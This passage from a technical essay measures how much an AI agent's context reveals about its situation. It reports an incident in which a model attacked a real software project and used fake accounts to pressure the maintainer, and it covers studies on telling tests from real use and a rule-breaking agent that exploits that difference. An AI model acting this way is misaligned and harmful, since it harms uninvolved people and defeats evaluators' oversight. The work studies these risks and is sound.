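If p is 0.2 and the agent pursues goals of up to 101 steps as well as possible, the error is at most 0.057. If it achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.08. So even an agent that is mediocre at very long tasks must encode an accurate model of its environment in its behaviour. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices.

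They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the reconstructed models still had low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a success rate of more than half the best possible.

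The method recovers something closer to the channel than to the posterior. It shows how the environment responds to actions, but an agent could know exactly how often a staging copy shows production names without knowing whether it is on one. Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem does not establish how the agent uses the model, or what it knows in a deeper sense. In a variant more relevant to beliefs, they assume that the agent acts competently according to its own model of the world, right or wrong, and the same procedure then recovers that model. The practical obstacle is that the agent has to pursue a long series of strange goals in earnest, and a language model might well conclude that it is in an experiment.

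### A stated fact that did not change the action

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to compare a model's statements with its actions. AISI had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

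In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The model had described the people involved as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed this run in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During the original run, the model had periodically replaced its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task, with another program simulating the results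 of its tool calls, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

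The researchers had put the information in the context, and it was recoverable, since the model stated it when asked, but it made no visible difference to the model's choice. An explicit prohibition in the same summary stopped most of the attacks, so the model had not simply ignored it.

One explanation is that Mythos 5, absorbed in the task, did not connect the facts with its own plan until it was asked the question. Across the models, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked. Another explanation is that the model knew the maintainer was real but did not care enough to change its decision. In gain-function terms, information about the maintainer has no value to an agent that loses nothing by harming a real person. These explanations call for different remedies, but the attack rate can't distinguish between them.

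The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models instead of six. The replay really was a simulation, which further complicates the results. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it suspected this too often for the results to be meaningful.

### Do language models update as Bayes' rule requires?

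A third explanation for the attacks is that Mythos 5 misjudged the evidence. For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

Odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis / its probability under the other)

Evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses should not change an agent's view of which is true. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent in the exercise because the maintainer's project contained CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this inference invalid, because a human developer who uses AI tools would have the same file. They compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Every model tested gave some, and Mythos 5 gave the most. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer, so a lack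 of ability does not explain these justifications.

Mythos 5 argued that real developers rarely advertise their use of AI tools so openly, while the designers of an exercise would do so on purpose. If that were true, the file would be evidence for its conclusion. The researchers judged the argument by their own view of how common such files are, so the error may lie in the model's beliefs about the world rather than in how it updates them. The example is therefore not quite a test of Bayes' rule. A stricter test would ask the model for its prior, the probability of the file under each hypothesis, and its conclusion, then check whether the four numbers agree. This would measure the model's coherence whether or not the numbers were accurate.

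Bayes' rule also requires that the possible posteriors average to the prior, so an agent can't expect the evidence to push its beliefs in a particular direction. The findings on this requirement are more suggestive. All the invalid justifications supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which also allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 gave that answer more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support it. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task. Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated separate incidents, in which Claude models tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that they were on the real internet.

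However, incidents are a biased sample. A model that wrongly decides a simulated person is real will usually leave that person alone, and nobody will investigate. The replay has a related weakness, because the maintainer was real in the original run and every edit pointed towards that. A fairer test would run the same task with a maintainer who is part of the exercise, add evidence of this, and check whether the model is as slow as it was in the original to accept a conclusion that works against finishing the task.

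## Estimating leakage from samples

The calculations so far started from a known channel. The hostname's table has only three columns, but a real agent's context can run to a hundred thousand words, and nobody can write down how likely each possible context is in each situation. An evaluator can instead run the agent many times in known situations, record each situation with the context it produced, and estimate the leakage from these pairs. The estimate holds only for the mix of situations the evaluator chose, including how often each was run.

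### Why counting fails

The obvious method is to count how often each observation occurred in each situation and use the frequencies as the channel. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) notes that LeakWatch, a well-known tool based on counting, needs far more examples than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of possible outputs. With four situations and three kinds of hostname, that product is only 12, so the requirement is easy to meet.

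Now suppose that every hostname ends in a random string, so no two runs have the same one. After 1,000 runs, the counted joint table has 1,000 columns, each with a single nonzero entry, 1/1,000. Adding up the largest entry in each column gives a posterior vulnerability of 1, as if the hostname always revealed the situation. If the evaluator instead tests the table on new runs, none of their hostnames appear in it, so the best available guess is always the test harness, T. That guess is right half the time, as if the hostname revealed nothing. The true posterior vulnerability is still 0.6, because the random string is unrelated to the situation.

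Cherubin and colleagues approximate how quickly counting improves on new runs. If there are M equally likely outputs, the probability that a new output is missing from n examples is q = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, and

Expected error ≈ (1 − q) × best possible error + q × error without the observation

With 10,000 possible outputs, q falls to a half after about 6,900 examples and to 1% after about 46,000. An agent's full context almost never repeats, so q stays close to 1 however many times the evaluator runs the agent.

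Counting can also overestimate leakage. In one test on 100,000 real locations with random noise added, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits, but the counting tool leakiEst estimated 2.59 bits.

### Using a classifier's error

F-BLEAU avoids estimating the channel at all. It estimates the Bayes risk, which is 1 minus the posterior vulnerability. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to predict a label, is a guessing strategy. If its error approaches the smallest possible one, that error is an estimate of the Bayes risk. The procedure is:

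1. Run the system on secrets drawn from the prior and record each secret with its output.
2. Set aside part of the data, such as a quarter, as a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the first n of the remaining examples and measure its error on the held-out set.
4. Repeat with larger n and with several kinds of classifier, and use the one whose error settles first.

The simplest classifier in F-BLEAU is the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the secret of the most similar training example. For an output that has occurred before, this is the same as counting. For a new output, counting uses only the prior, while the nearest-neighbour rule can use similar outputs. If the number of possible outputs is finite, every output eventually appears in the training data, so the error converges to the Bayes risk.

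If the number of possible outputs is unlimited, one neighbour is not enough. Suppose our measure of similarity puts hostnames of the same kind close together and uses the random strings only to break ties. The nearest example is a random earlier run with the same kind of name. Of runs with a sandbox name, 80% are in T and 20% are on the staging copy, so a new run with such a name and its neighbour are both in T or both on the staging copy with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Over all three kinds of name, the one-neighbour rule is right only 50.3% of the time, and more examples do not improve this.

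The remedy is a majority vote among k neighbours, where k grows with the number of examples but much more slowly, for instance as its logarithm. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the error of this rule converges to the Bayes risk under very weak conditions. Researchers call a rule universally consistent if its error converges in this way for every distribution. With more examples, the vote for the hostname would increasingly favour the most common situation for each kind of name, and the success rate would approach 60%.

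### How many examples it took

Cherubin and colleagues tested the rules on systems whose Bayes risk they could calculate. The table gives the number of examples each method needed to get within 5% of the true value, or within 0.05 where the true value is close to zero. The last column uses the better of two versions of the vote.

| System | Counting | One neighbour | Vote among neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
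| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, little noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| The same, with noise that has two peaks | 44,715 | 568 | 754 |
| 100 secrets, 10,000 outputs, more noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| 400 map squares, 115,600 outputs | not in 75,000 | not in 75,000 | 19,948–59,875 |
| 2 secrets, 10,000 outputs, misleading neighbours | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

The nearest-neighbour rule needs about a hundredth as many examples as counting when there is little noise, because nearby outputs almost always come from the same secret. It loses most of this advantage with more noise, because the outputs of different secrets overlap and a single neighbour is unreliable.

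The number of examples needed depends more on how many outputs occur than on how many are possible. A different way of disguising the map squares produced only 19 distinct outputs in 100,000 samples in one setting, and all the methods then got within 5% after fewer than 1,700 examples. This suggests that an evaluator should first discard any parts of the context that cannot depend on the situation, if these can be identified with confidence.

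Cherubin and colleagues also reanalysed timing data from the chips in European passports, where the secret is whether two messages came from the same passport, which a random guess gets right half the time. For two of the four countries' passports, leakiEst found no evidence of a leak, but F-BLEAU's classifiers were right 51% and 54% of the time. They take this as proof that an attack exists. But with only about 1,000 examples, chance alone could easily move the success rate by 3 percentage points, so the 51% is weak evidence.

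### No guarantee for every system

Counting performs best in the last row of the table. The researchers designed that system so that even outputs always come from one secret and odd outputs from the other, so an output's immediate neighbours always point to the wrong secret. The scheduler described earlier, which sends an agent's next task to the test harness if a request number is odd, has the same structure.

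David Wolpert proved in his no-free-lunch theorem that all learning rules, including random guessing, are equally good at predicting outputs that were not in their training data, when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible distributions. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that for any two rules, each converges faster than the other on some system, so an evaluator should always try several.

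Contexts from the same situation usually resemble each other, which is why similarity helped in most of the experiments, so a uniform average over all possible channels may not represent real ones. A second result does not depend on such an average. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, state that no classification rule approaches the Bayes risk at a specified rate for all distributions. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) describe the convergence as arbitrarily slow for some distributions. Universal consistency therefore guarantees that the estimate will eventually be right, but does not limit how many runs that takes.

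An evaluator also can't easily tell when the estimate has converged. Cherubin and colleagues could, because they knew the true values. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* that researchers had usually compared such estimators only on synthetic data, where the true values are known. With a real agent, the evaluator can only see whether the error has stopped falling, which can happen before the estimate converges. For example, if there were a million request numbers, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 1,000 runs would show a steady error of about 50%, although anyone who knew the scheduler's rule could identify every test.

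### Estimating what an observation is worth

F-BLEAU estimates the chance of guessing the secret exactly. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to any gain function by changing the training data so that the classifier learns to predict the best action instead of the secret.

In the deletion task, acting freely is worth 1 or, on the live system, 0, and asking first is worth 0.6. Multiplying by 5 turns these gains into whole numbers. The evaluator then replaces each training example with copies of its context, labelled with actions in proportion to what they are worth:

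| Where the run took place | Copies labelled "act freely" | Copies labelled "ask first" |
|---|---|---|
| Test harness or staging copy | 5 | 3 |
| Live system | 0 | 3 |

An ordinary classifier trained to predict the label learns to choose the more common label for each kind of context, which is the action with the higher expected gain. For example, 76% of runs with a production hostname are live, so "ask first" has more copies. The evaluator then applies the classifier to held-out runs in their original form and averages the gains of the actions it chooses.

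Romanelli and colleagues prove that the g-vulnerability equals the best possible success rate on the new data multiplied by a constant. Here each run produces 6.75 copies on average, and the constant is 6.75 / 5 = 1.35. The best classifier predicts 61.3% of the labels correctly, so the g-vulnerability is 0.8275, which matches the value calculated earlier from the full table.

This version needs only a list of recorded runs, but large gains can inflate the training set. A second version avoids this if the evaluator can choose the situations. It picks an action at random, with probability proportional to the action's expected gain under the prior. It then picks a situation with probability proportional to the situation's contribution to that gain, and runs the system there. For "act freely", two thirds of the runs would be in the test harness and one third on staging. The extra randomness usually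 makes the second version a little less accurate.

The paper also gives a guarantee for finite samples that is consistent with the results above. It splits the error in two. The error from measuring the classifier on n held-out examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the distribution. The error from imperfect training also shrinks with more training examples, but its bound grows with the number of rules the classifier could have learned. One test case had 16,000 possible outputs and 45 possible guesses, so there were 45^16,000 possible rules. To guarantee that imperfect training adds at most 5 percentage points of error, the formula would require about 50 million examples. For free text, it would require more than anyone could collect. An evaluator can reduce the requirement by considering fewer rules, but the guarantee then covers only the best rule among them.

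In practice, the method did much better than the guarantee. The researchers tried it on four problems:

- An observer had two tries at guessing one of ten numbers from one of 16,000 noisy outputs.
- An observer tried to locate someone among 400 map squares, with partial credit for nearby squares.
- An observer tried to tell from noisy hospital statistics whether a particular heart patient was in the data, with double gain for serious cases.
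- An observer tried to guess the seventh bit of a 128-bit password from the time a login took.

The experiments used at most 50,000 training examples and repeated each measurement with 5 training sets and 50 held-out sets. On the first problem, where the true g-vulnerability was 0.892, counting was far less accurate than either nearest neighbours or neural networks. Counting was competitive on the map and password problems, which had only 400 and 128 possible outputs respectively. Neural networks beat nearest neighbours on all four problems, which is encouraging for text, where the similarity between two contexts is hard to measure.

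Romanelli and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can miss rare outputs. A clue that appears in one run in a million will probably be missing from the training data, so the estimate will leave it out, even if the clue is very useful when it appears. An agent that waits for one unmistakable sign before breaking a rule would benefit from such a clue.

### Which way the estimate errs

A trained classifier is one strategy for guessing the situation, so its true success rate can't exceed the Bayes vulnerability, and its score on held-out runs estimates a lower bound on that vulnerability. A high score shows that the context reveals the situation, but a low score may mean either that little leaks or that the classifier failed to detect it. The same is true of g-vulnerability, with the average gain in place of the success rate. The classifier's score doesn't measure how much the agent itself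 can extract, which may be more or less.

An evaluator can push the score above the true value by testing the classifier on its own training data, or by trying many classifiers on the same held-out runs and reporting the best score. For example, twenty classifiers that guess at random between two equally likely situations will average about 50% on 100 held-out runs, but the best one will typically score about 59%. The evaluator should choose the classifier using one set of runs and score it on another.

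An upper limit is harder to obtain. Cherubin and colleagues give one based on a theorem by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart. If there are m situations and the one-neighbour rule has error R, then

Bayes risk ≥ (m − 1)/m × [1 − √(1 − R × m/(m − 1))]

For the hostnames with random endings, R is 0.497 and m is 4, so the Bayes risk is at least 0.315. The vulnerability is therefore at most 0.685, compared with the true value of 0.6. The formula assumes unlimited training data, so with a finite sample it gives another estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

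### How many held-out runs

The uncertainty from the held-out set is much easier to control. If a classifier's true success rate is p and the n held-out runs are independent, the measured rate will be within this margin of p about 95% of the time:

Margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

The margin is widest when p is 0.5. Solving for n at that value gives about 385 runs for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 9,600, or 25 times as many, for a margin of 1 point. These counts don't include training runs.

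If the prior is known, a small error in vulnerability becomes an error in min-entropy leakage, in bits, of about

1.44 × error in vulnerability / vulnerability

For the hostname, the true leakage is 0.26 bits. If the evaluator measures a vulnerability of 0.6 with a margin of error of ±0.05, the leakage is between 0.14 and 0.38 bits. A margin of ±0.01 narrows this range to between 0.24 and 0.29 bits.

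Estimating leakage takes more runs when the secret is hard to guess, because the error in bits depends on the size of the error relative to the vulnerability. Suppose an agent is working for one of 1,000 customers, and its context raises the chance of naming the right one from 0.1% to 1%. A margin of error of 5 percentage points would be useless here. Measuring the 1% to within a tenth of its value, which puts the leakage estimate within about 0.15 bits, takes about 38,000 held-out runs.

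Runs that share a machine or a task are not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. The margin accounts only for random variation in the held-out sample. It does not account for the gap between this classifier and the best possible one, which cannot be measured with any number of held-out runs.

### Measuring leaks out of language models

In 2026, several teams made similar estimates of leakage in the opposite direction, from a language model to an outside reader. They put a secret in the model's context and measured how much the reader could learn about it from what the model wrote. This is similar to measuring what an agent's context reveals about its situation, because in both cases the experimenter knows the secret, the observation is free text, and a classifier has to connect the two.

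Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues tested eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026). They gave each model a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number, told it to keep the number private, and made ordinary requests that didn't mention it. For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secret numbers, collected ten responses per secret to each request, and trained classifiers to predict the digits from the responses. They held out a tenth of the secrets, along with all the responses collected for them, to score the classifiers.

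All eight models refused to reveal the secret when asked directly, but the best classifiers still recovered every held-out two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit numbers, they recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini, whereas a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. The classifiers did no better than chance on GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast when the numbers had four or more digits.

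With about 100 held-out secrets, the 82% result has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. It is also the best result from many combinations of request and classifier, which probably raises it somewhat. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the difference from chance.

The team also measured each classifier's average logarithmic loss, whose expected value is never below the remaining entropy. For two-digit numbers, which start with 6.64 bits of entropy, the lowest loss was 0.54 bits for Gemini and 2.06 bits for Opus. But other classifiers, or the same ones scored differently, identified every number from Opus correctly, so almost no entropy can remain. The 2.06 bits mostly reflect inaccurate probability estimates, and subtracting them from 6.64 would greatly understate the mutual information.

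In a second experiment, the secret was whether each of 15 personal memories from one user's profile was in the context of Opus 4.6. A trained classifier's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.319. The difference was only 0.058 for another language model, which looked for explicit mentions of the memory. If each memory were present half the time, the classifier would be right 66% of the time and this model 53%. An evaluator who had used only this model would have concluded that almost nothing leaked.

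The classifiers for two-digit numbers stopped improving after 200–400 training secrets on the models that leaked most, and never rose above chance on GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that the channel, not the amount of data, limited the classifiers. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped them, but a different classifier might have detected more leakage.

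Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found that a model can detect the secret behind another model's stories more accurately than the model that wrote them. They gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader model then saw two stories and had to say which one had a given word as its secret. DeepSeek V3.2 was right about its own stories 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right about the same stories 87% of the time.

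A score below chance can also be evidence of a leak. When told to avoid anything associated with the secret word, GPT-5.4 wrote stories so far from the word that it later answered correctly only 8.8% of the time. Reversing its answers would give 91.2% accuracy, or 0.87 bits of min-entropy leakage out of a possible 1. As a check on the method, the researchers also asked for short jokes. Models often told the same stock joke whatever the secret was, and the scores stayed close to 50%. Each main score rests on 420 comparisons, but these come from pairing the stories for just 15 words in every possible way, so the margins of error are wider than they would be for 420 independent trials.

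*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) measures leakage when a model has to reveal something on purpose. The model sees a category, a list of 10–12 words and the secret word among them. It writes a message of up to five words that should show an ally that it knows the secret without revealing the word to an outsider. The benchmark has 1,394 problems in 117 categories. Three other language models play the outsider, and leakage is the probability they assign to the secret word, rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 100. A second score, utility, measures on the same scale how well an ally who knows the word can tell the message apart from five decoys.

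| Writer | Utility | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 |

With 12 words to choose from, a leakage of 69.2 means the outsider gives the secret a probability of about 0.72, up from 0.08. The result for people somewhat overstates how well they do, because Avsian and Heck kept the best of three messages for each of 117 problems. They also count below-chance scores as zero leakage, which would hide a reversal like the one Holtzman and West found.

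The three outsiders ranked the writers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.95 for leakage, but their agreement doesn't show that they found all the leaked information. Avsian and Heck also asked five people to play the outsider on one message from each category. Individually, these people named the secret word 45% of the time, but the most common of their five answers was right 68% of the time.

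## Telling evaluation from deployment

Researchers have measured agents' knowledge of whether a session is a test or real use (usually called evaluation and deployment) far more than their knowledge of any other fact about their situation. This fact has only two values, and experimenters can collect many examples of each, so the classifier methods from the previous section apply directly.

### Asking models to tell the two apart

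*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed language models 746 transcripts of sessions with AI systems and asked which came from tests. The 413 test transcripts came from 29 benchmarks, including exam questions, hacking challenges and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. The other 333 were mostly real chats and coding sessions from public sources.

Twelve models acted as judges. After reading a transcript, a judge answered up to five closed questions, such as whether the output would probably go to a user or to somebody scoring it. The judge's score for the transcript is the fraction of its answers that indicated a test.

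The wording of the questions strongly affected the judges' answers. When GPT-5.4 was asked for the likely motive behind tasks from a software benchmark, it almost always answered that somebody wanted practical work done, but when asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark, it said yes more than 89% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore put together a pool of 20 questions, four of them from an earlier study, and chose for each judge the ones that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. Using one set for every judge lowered the results by up to 0.08 on the scale described next.

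That scale is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, called the AUC earlier. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real session, with ties counting as half.

Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Four open models from Chinese companies scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest model in each closed family scored highest, although Anthropic's improvement partly reflects size, because Haiku is its smallest model. The comparison between Google's Pro models is fairer, with 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

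The method comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), which tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. The two benchmarks use different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not by itself show that models have improved.

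### A judge is not the agent

The judges read finished transcripts, but an agent has to act before its transcript is complete. When it runs its first command, it may have seen only its instructions. But the agent can see some information that the judges couldn't. Li and colleagues showed the judges the tool calls in each agent's history but not the list of tools the agent could have used, and such a list may be a clue to whether the agent is being evaluated.

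The judges also had to consider whether they were looking at a test, a question an agent may never consider on its own. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't recognise one without being asked. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Asking about tests may also make every transcript look more like a test. If this raises all scores equally, the AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Li and colleagues concede that the effect may be stronger for ambiguous transcripts, in which case it would distort the AUROC too.

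Some clues in the transcripts come from how the researchers collected them. In one experiment, six models scored about 50 real sessions from each of the six on how much they looked like real use. The model that wrote a session accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, though it should have made no difference because all the sessions were real. Every judge thought Claude Opus 4.5's sessions looked most like real use.

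To find out why, Li and colleagues kept only the first user message from each session and had the judge write its own reply. The order then reversed, and the requests that users had sent to Opus 4.5 looked the most like tests. Opus 4.5's writing style had made its sessions seem real. A working agent can't use this clue, because it writes in its own style in both tests and real use.

Li and colleagues recommend comparing tests with real sessions from the same family of models. When those are unavailable, they adjust the scores, which raises the AUROC by 0.03–0.07. But the adjustment applies only to transcripts from real use, so an observer would need to know which transcripts those were before making it. The unadjusted figures, 0.76 to 0.89, are therefore the right ones for estimating leakage.

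The mix of transcripts also helps distinguish tests from real sessions, since chats make up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the real sessions. If tests and real sessions were equally common, a reader who knew only whether a transcript was a chat could be right 60% of the time by guessing that chats are tests and everything else is real. An operator studying a coding agent should therefore compare coding tests with real coding sessions.

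Public transcripts are also unlikely to match any company's actual traffic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of weakness in all 19 studies it reviewed, which covered models released up to mid-2025. None gave strong grounds for extending its findings to real deployments.

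### What system cards report about newer models

The newest judges in EvalDetectBench date from March 2026, and their developers have since released stronger models. The system cards, or safety reports, published with these models mostly state how often a model shows signs of suspecting a test.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has the most detailed figures. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links a specific choice the model made to its belief that it was in a test. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and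 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the belief changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Other cards report similar findings. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

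None of these percentages can be converted into leakage, because each gives only one row of the channel. If Mythos 5.2 also treated 43% of real sessions as tests, its suspicion would carry no information about which kind of session it was in. If it never suspected a test in real use, and tests and real sessions were equally likely, an observer who knew whether it was suspicious could correctly identify the kind of session 71.5% of the time. Anthropic would have to score real sessions in the same way to find out which case is closer to the truth.

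### From AUROC to bits

EvalDetectBench covers both rows, so we can estimate leakage from its results. To turn a judge's score into a guess, we choose a threshold and call every transcript above it a test. The hit rate is the share of tests that score above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of real sessions that do. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls, starting at (0, 0) and ending at (1, 1). Random guessing gives the diagonal between these points.

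If tests and real sessions are equally likely, a threshold's accuracy is

Accuracy = ½ × hit rate + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate) = (1 + J) / 2

J is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is the ROC curve's height above the diagonal. The best threshold maximizes J. The AUROC sets upper and lower bounds on this maximum but does not determine it.

For the lower limit on accuracy, note that the curve never rises more than J above the diagonal. The largest area it could then have under it is the whole unit square minus a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − J:

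AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)² / 2

The upper limit holds if the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. A concave curve lies on or above the two straight lines that join its ends to the point where it is farthest above the diagonal. The area under these lines is (1 + J) / 2, which is also the best accuracy, so the best accuracy can't exceed the AUROC. Concavity is a mild assumption, because an observer can fill in any dent in the curve by choosing at random between two thresholds.

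Rearranging the first inequality and combining it with the second gives

1 − √[(1 − AUROC) / 2] ≤ best accuracy ≤ AUROC

At even odds, the chance of a correct guess without the transcript is ½, so the min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of twice the accuracy:

| AUROC | Best accuracy | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76, the lowest in EvalDetectBench | 0.65–0.76 | 0.39–0.60 bits |
| 0.89, the highest in EvalDetectBench | 0.77–0.89 | 0.61–0.83 bits |
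| 0.95, Needham and colleagues' best for agents | 0.84–0.95 | 0.75–0.93 bits |

The hostname in the running example lets us check the formula. Its AUROC for telling the test harness from the other three situations is 0.84, so by the formula the best accuracy is between 0.72 and 0.84. The true value, calculated earlier, is 0.8.

These ranges describe the judge's score. As with any classifier, the lower end is also a lower limit for the transcript, apart from sampling error, but the transcript's true value could be above the upper end.

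### Two readers with the same AUROC

The two ends of each range correspond to different kinds of evidence. An AUROC of 0.89 could come from a reader who is certain in 53% of test sessions and 53% of real ones, and can only guess in the rest. This reader's accuracy is 0.77, the lower end of the range. The same AUROC could also come from a reader who always has a view and is right 89% of the time, which is the upper end.

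Now recall the agent that gains 1 by breaking a rule in real use and loses 4 by breaking it in a test. It would rather have the first reader's evidence:

| At even odds | Certain or clueless | Always 89% sure |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Best accuracy | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.61 bits | 0.83 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Rule-breaking agent's expected gain | 0.27 | 0.23 |

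With the first reader's evidence, the agent breaks the rule only when it is certain that the session is real. With the second reader's evidence, it breaks the rule whenever the session looks real, and 11% of those sessions are tests. The AUROC and the accuracy don't show this difference, so an evaluator worried about this agent should publish the whole ROC curve, or at least how often a judge is certain and right.

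### How far behaviour can differ

Recognising tests matters mainly because a model might behave differently in them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, uses mutual information to limit how large this difference can be. Each action has a loss between 0 and B, and the policy risk gap is the difference between the average loss in tests and in real use. The theorem is

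Gap ≤ B × √(2 × I)

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof has three steps. First, the gap is at most B times the total variation distance between the distributions of the agent's actions in tests and in real use. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of actions. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of twice the mutual information between the action and the kind of session. Third, the agent's actions depend on the kind of session only through what the agent observes, so by the data-processing inequality they can't carry more information about the kind of session than the observations do.

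The first step needs an assumption that the theorem omits. Santos-Grueiro allows the same action to have different losses in tests and in real use, but the proof uses a single loss function for both. Consider an agent that deletes records in every session and cannot tell tests from real use. If deletion has a loss of 0 in a test and 1 on a live system, the gap is 1 although the mutual information is zero. The theorem holds if evaluators judge an action the same way in both settings, for instance by the harm it would do on a live system, which they usually want to do anyway.

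With that assumption we can calculate the largest possible gap exactly. Let the loss run from 0 to 1, and let ℓ(y) be the agent's average loss after observation y. Then

Loss in use − loss in tests = Σ [p(y | use) − p(y | test)] × ℓ(y)

The sum over observations is largest if the agent behaves as badly as possible after every observation that is more likely in real use than in evaluation, and perfectly after every other one. This maximum, D, is the sum of the positive differences in the brackets, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations.

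Bayes vulnerability contains the same sum. At even odds, the chance of guessing correctly whether the session is a test is

V = ½ × Σ max [p(y | test), p(y | use)] = ½ × (1 + D)

because the larger of the two probabilities is p(y | test) plus any positive difference, and the probabilities p(y | test) sum to 1. Therefore

Largest gap = D = 2V − 1

An agent that can tell evaluation from deployment no better than chance must behave the same on average in both, while one that can always tell may behave perfectly in every test and as badly as possible in real use. For the hostname, V is 0.8 and the largest possible gap in average behavior is 0.6, while the mutual-information bound on that gap is 0.72. When the mutual information is above 0.72 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer rules out any gap.

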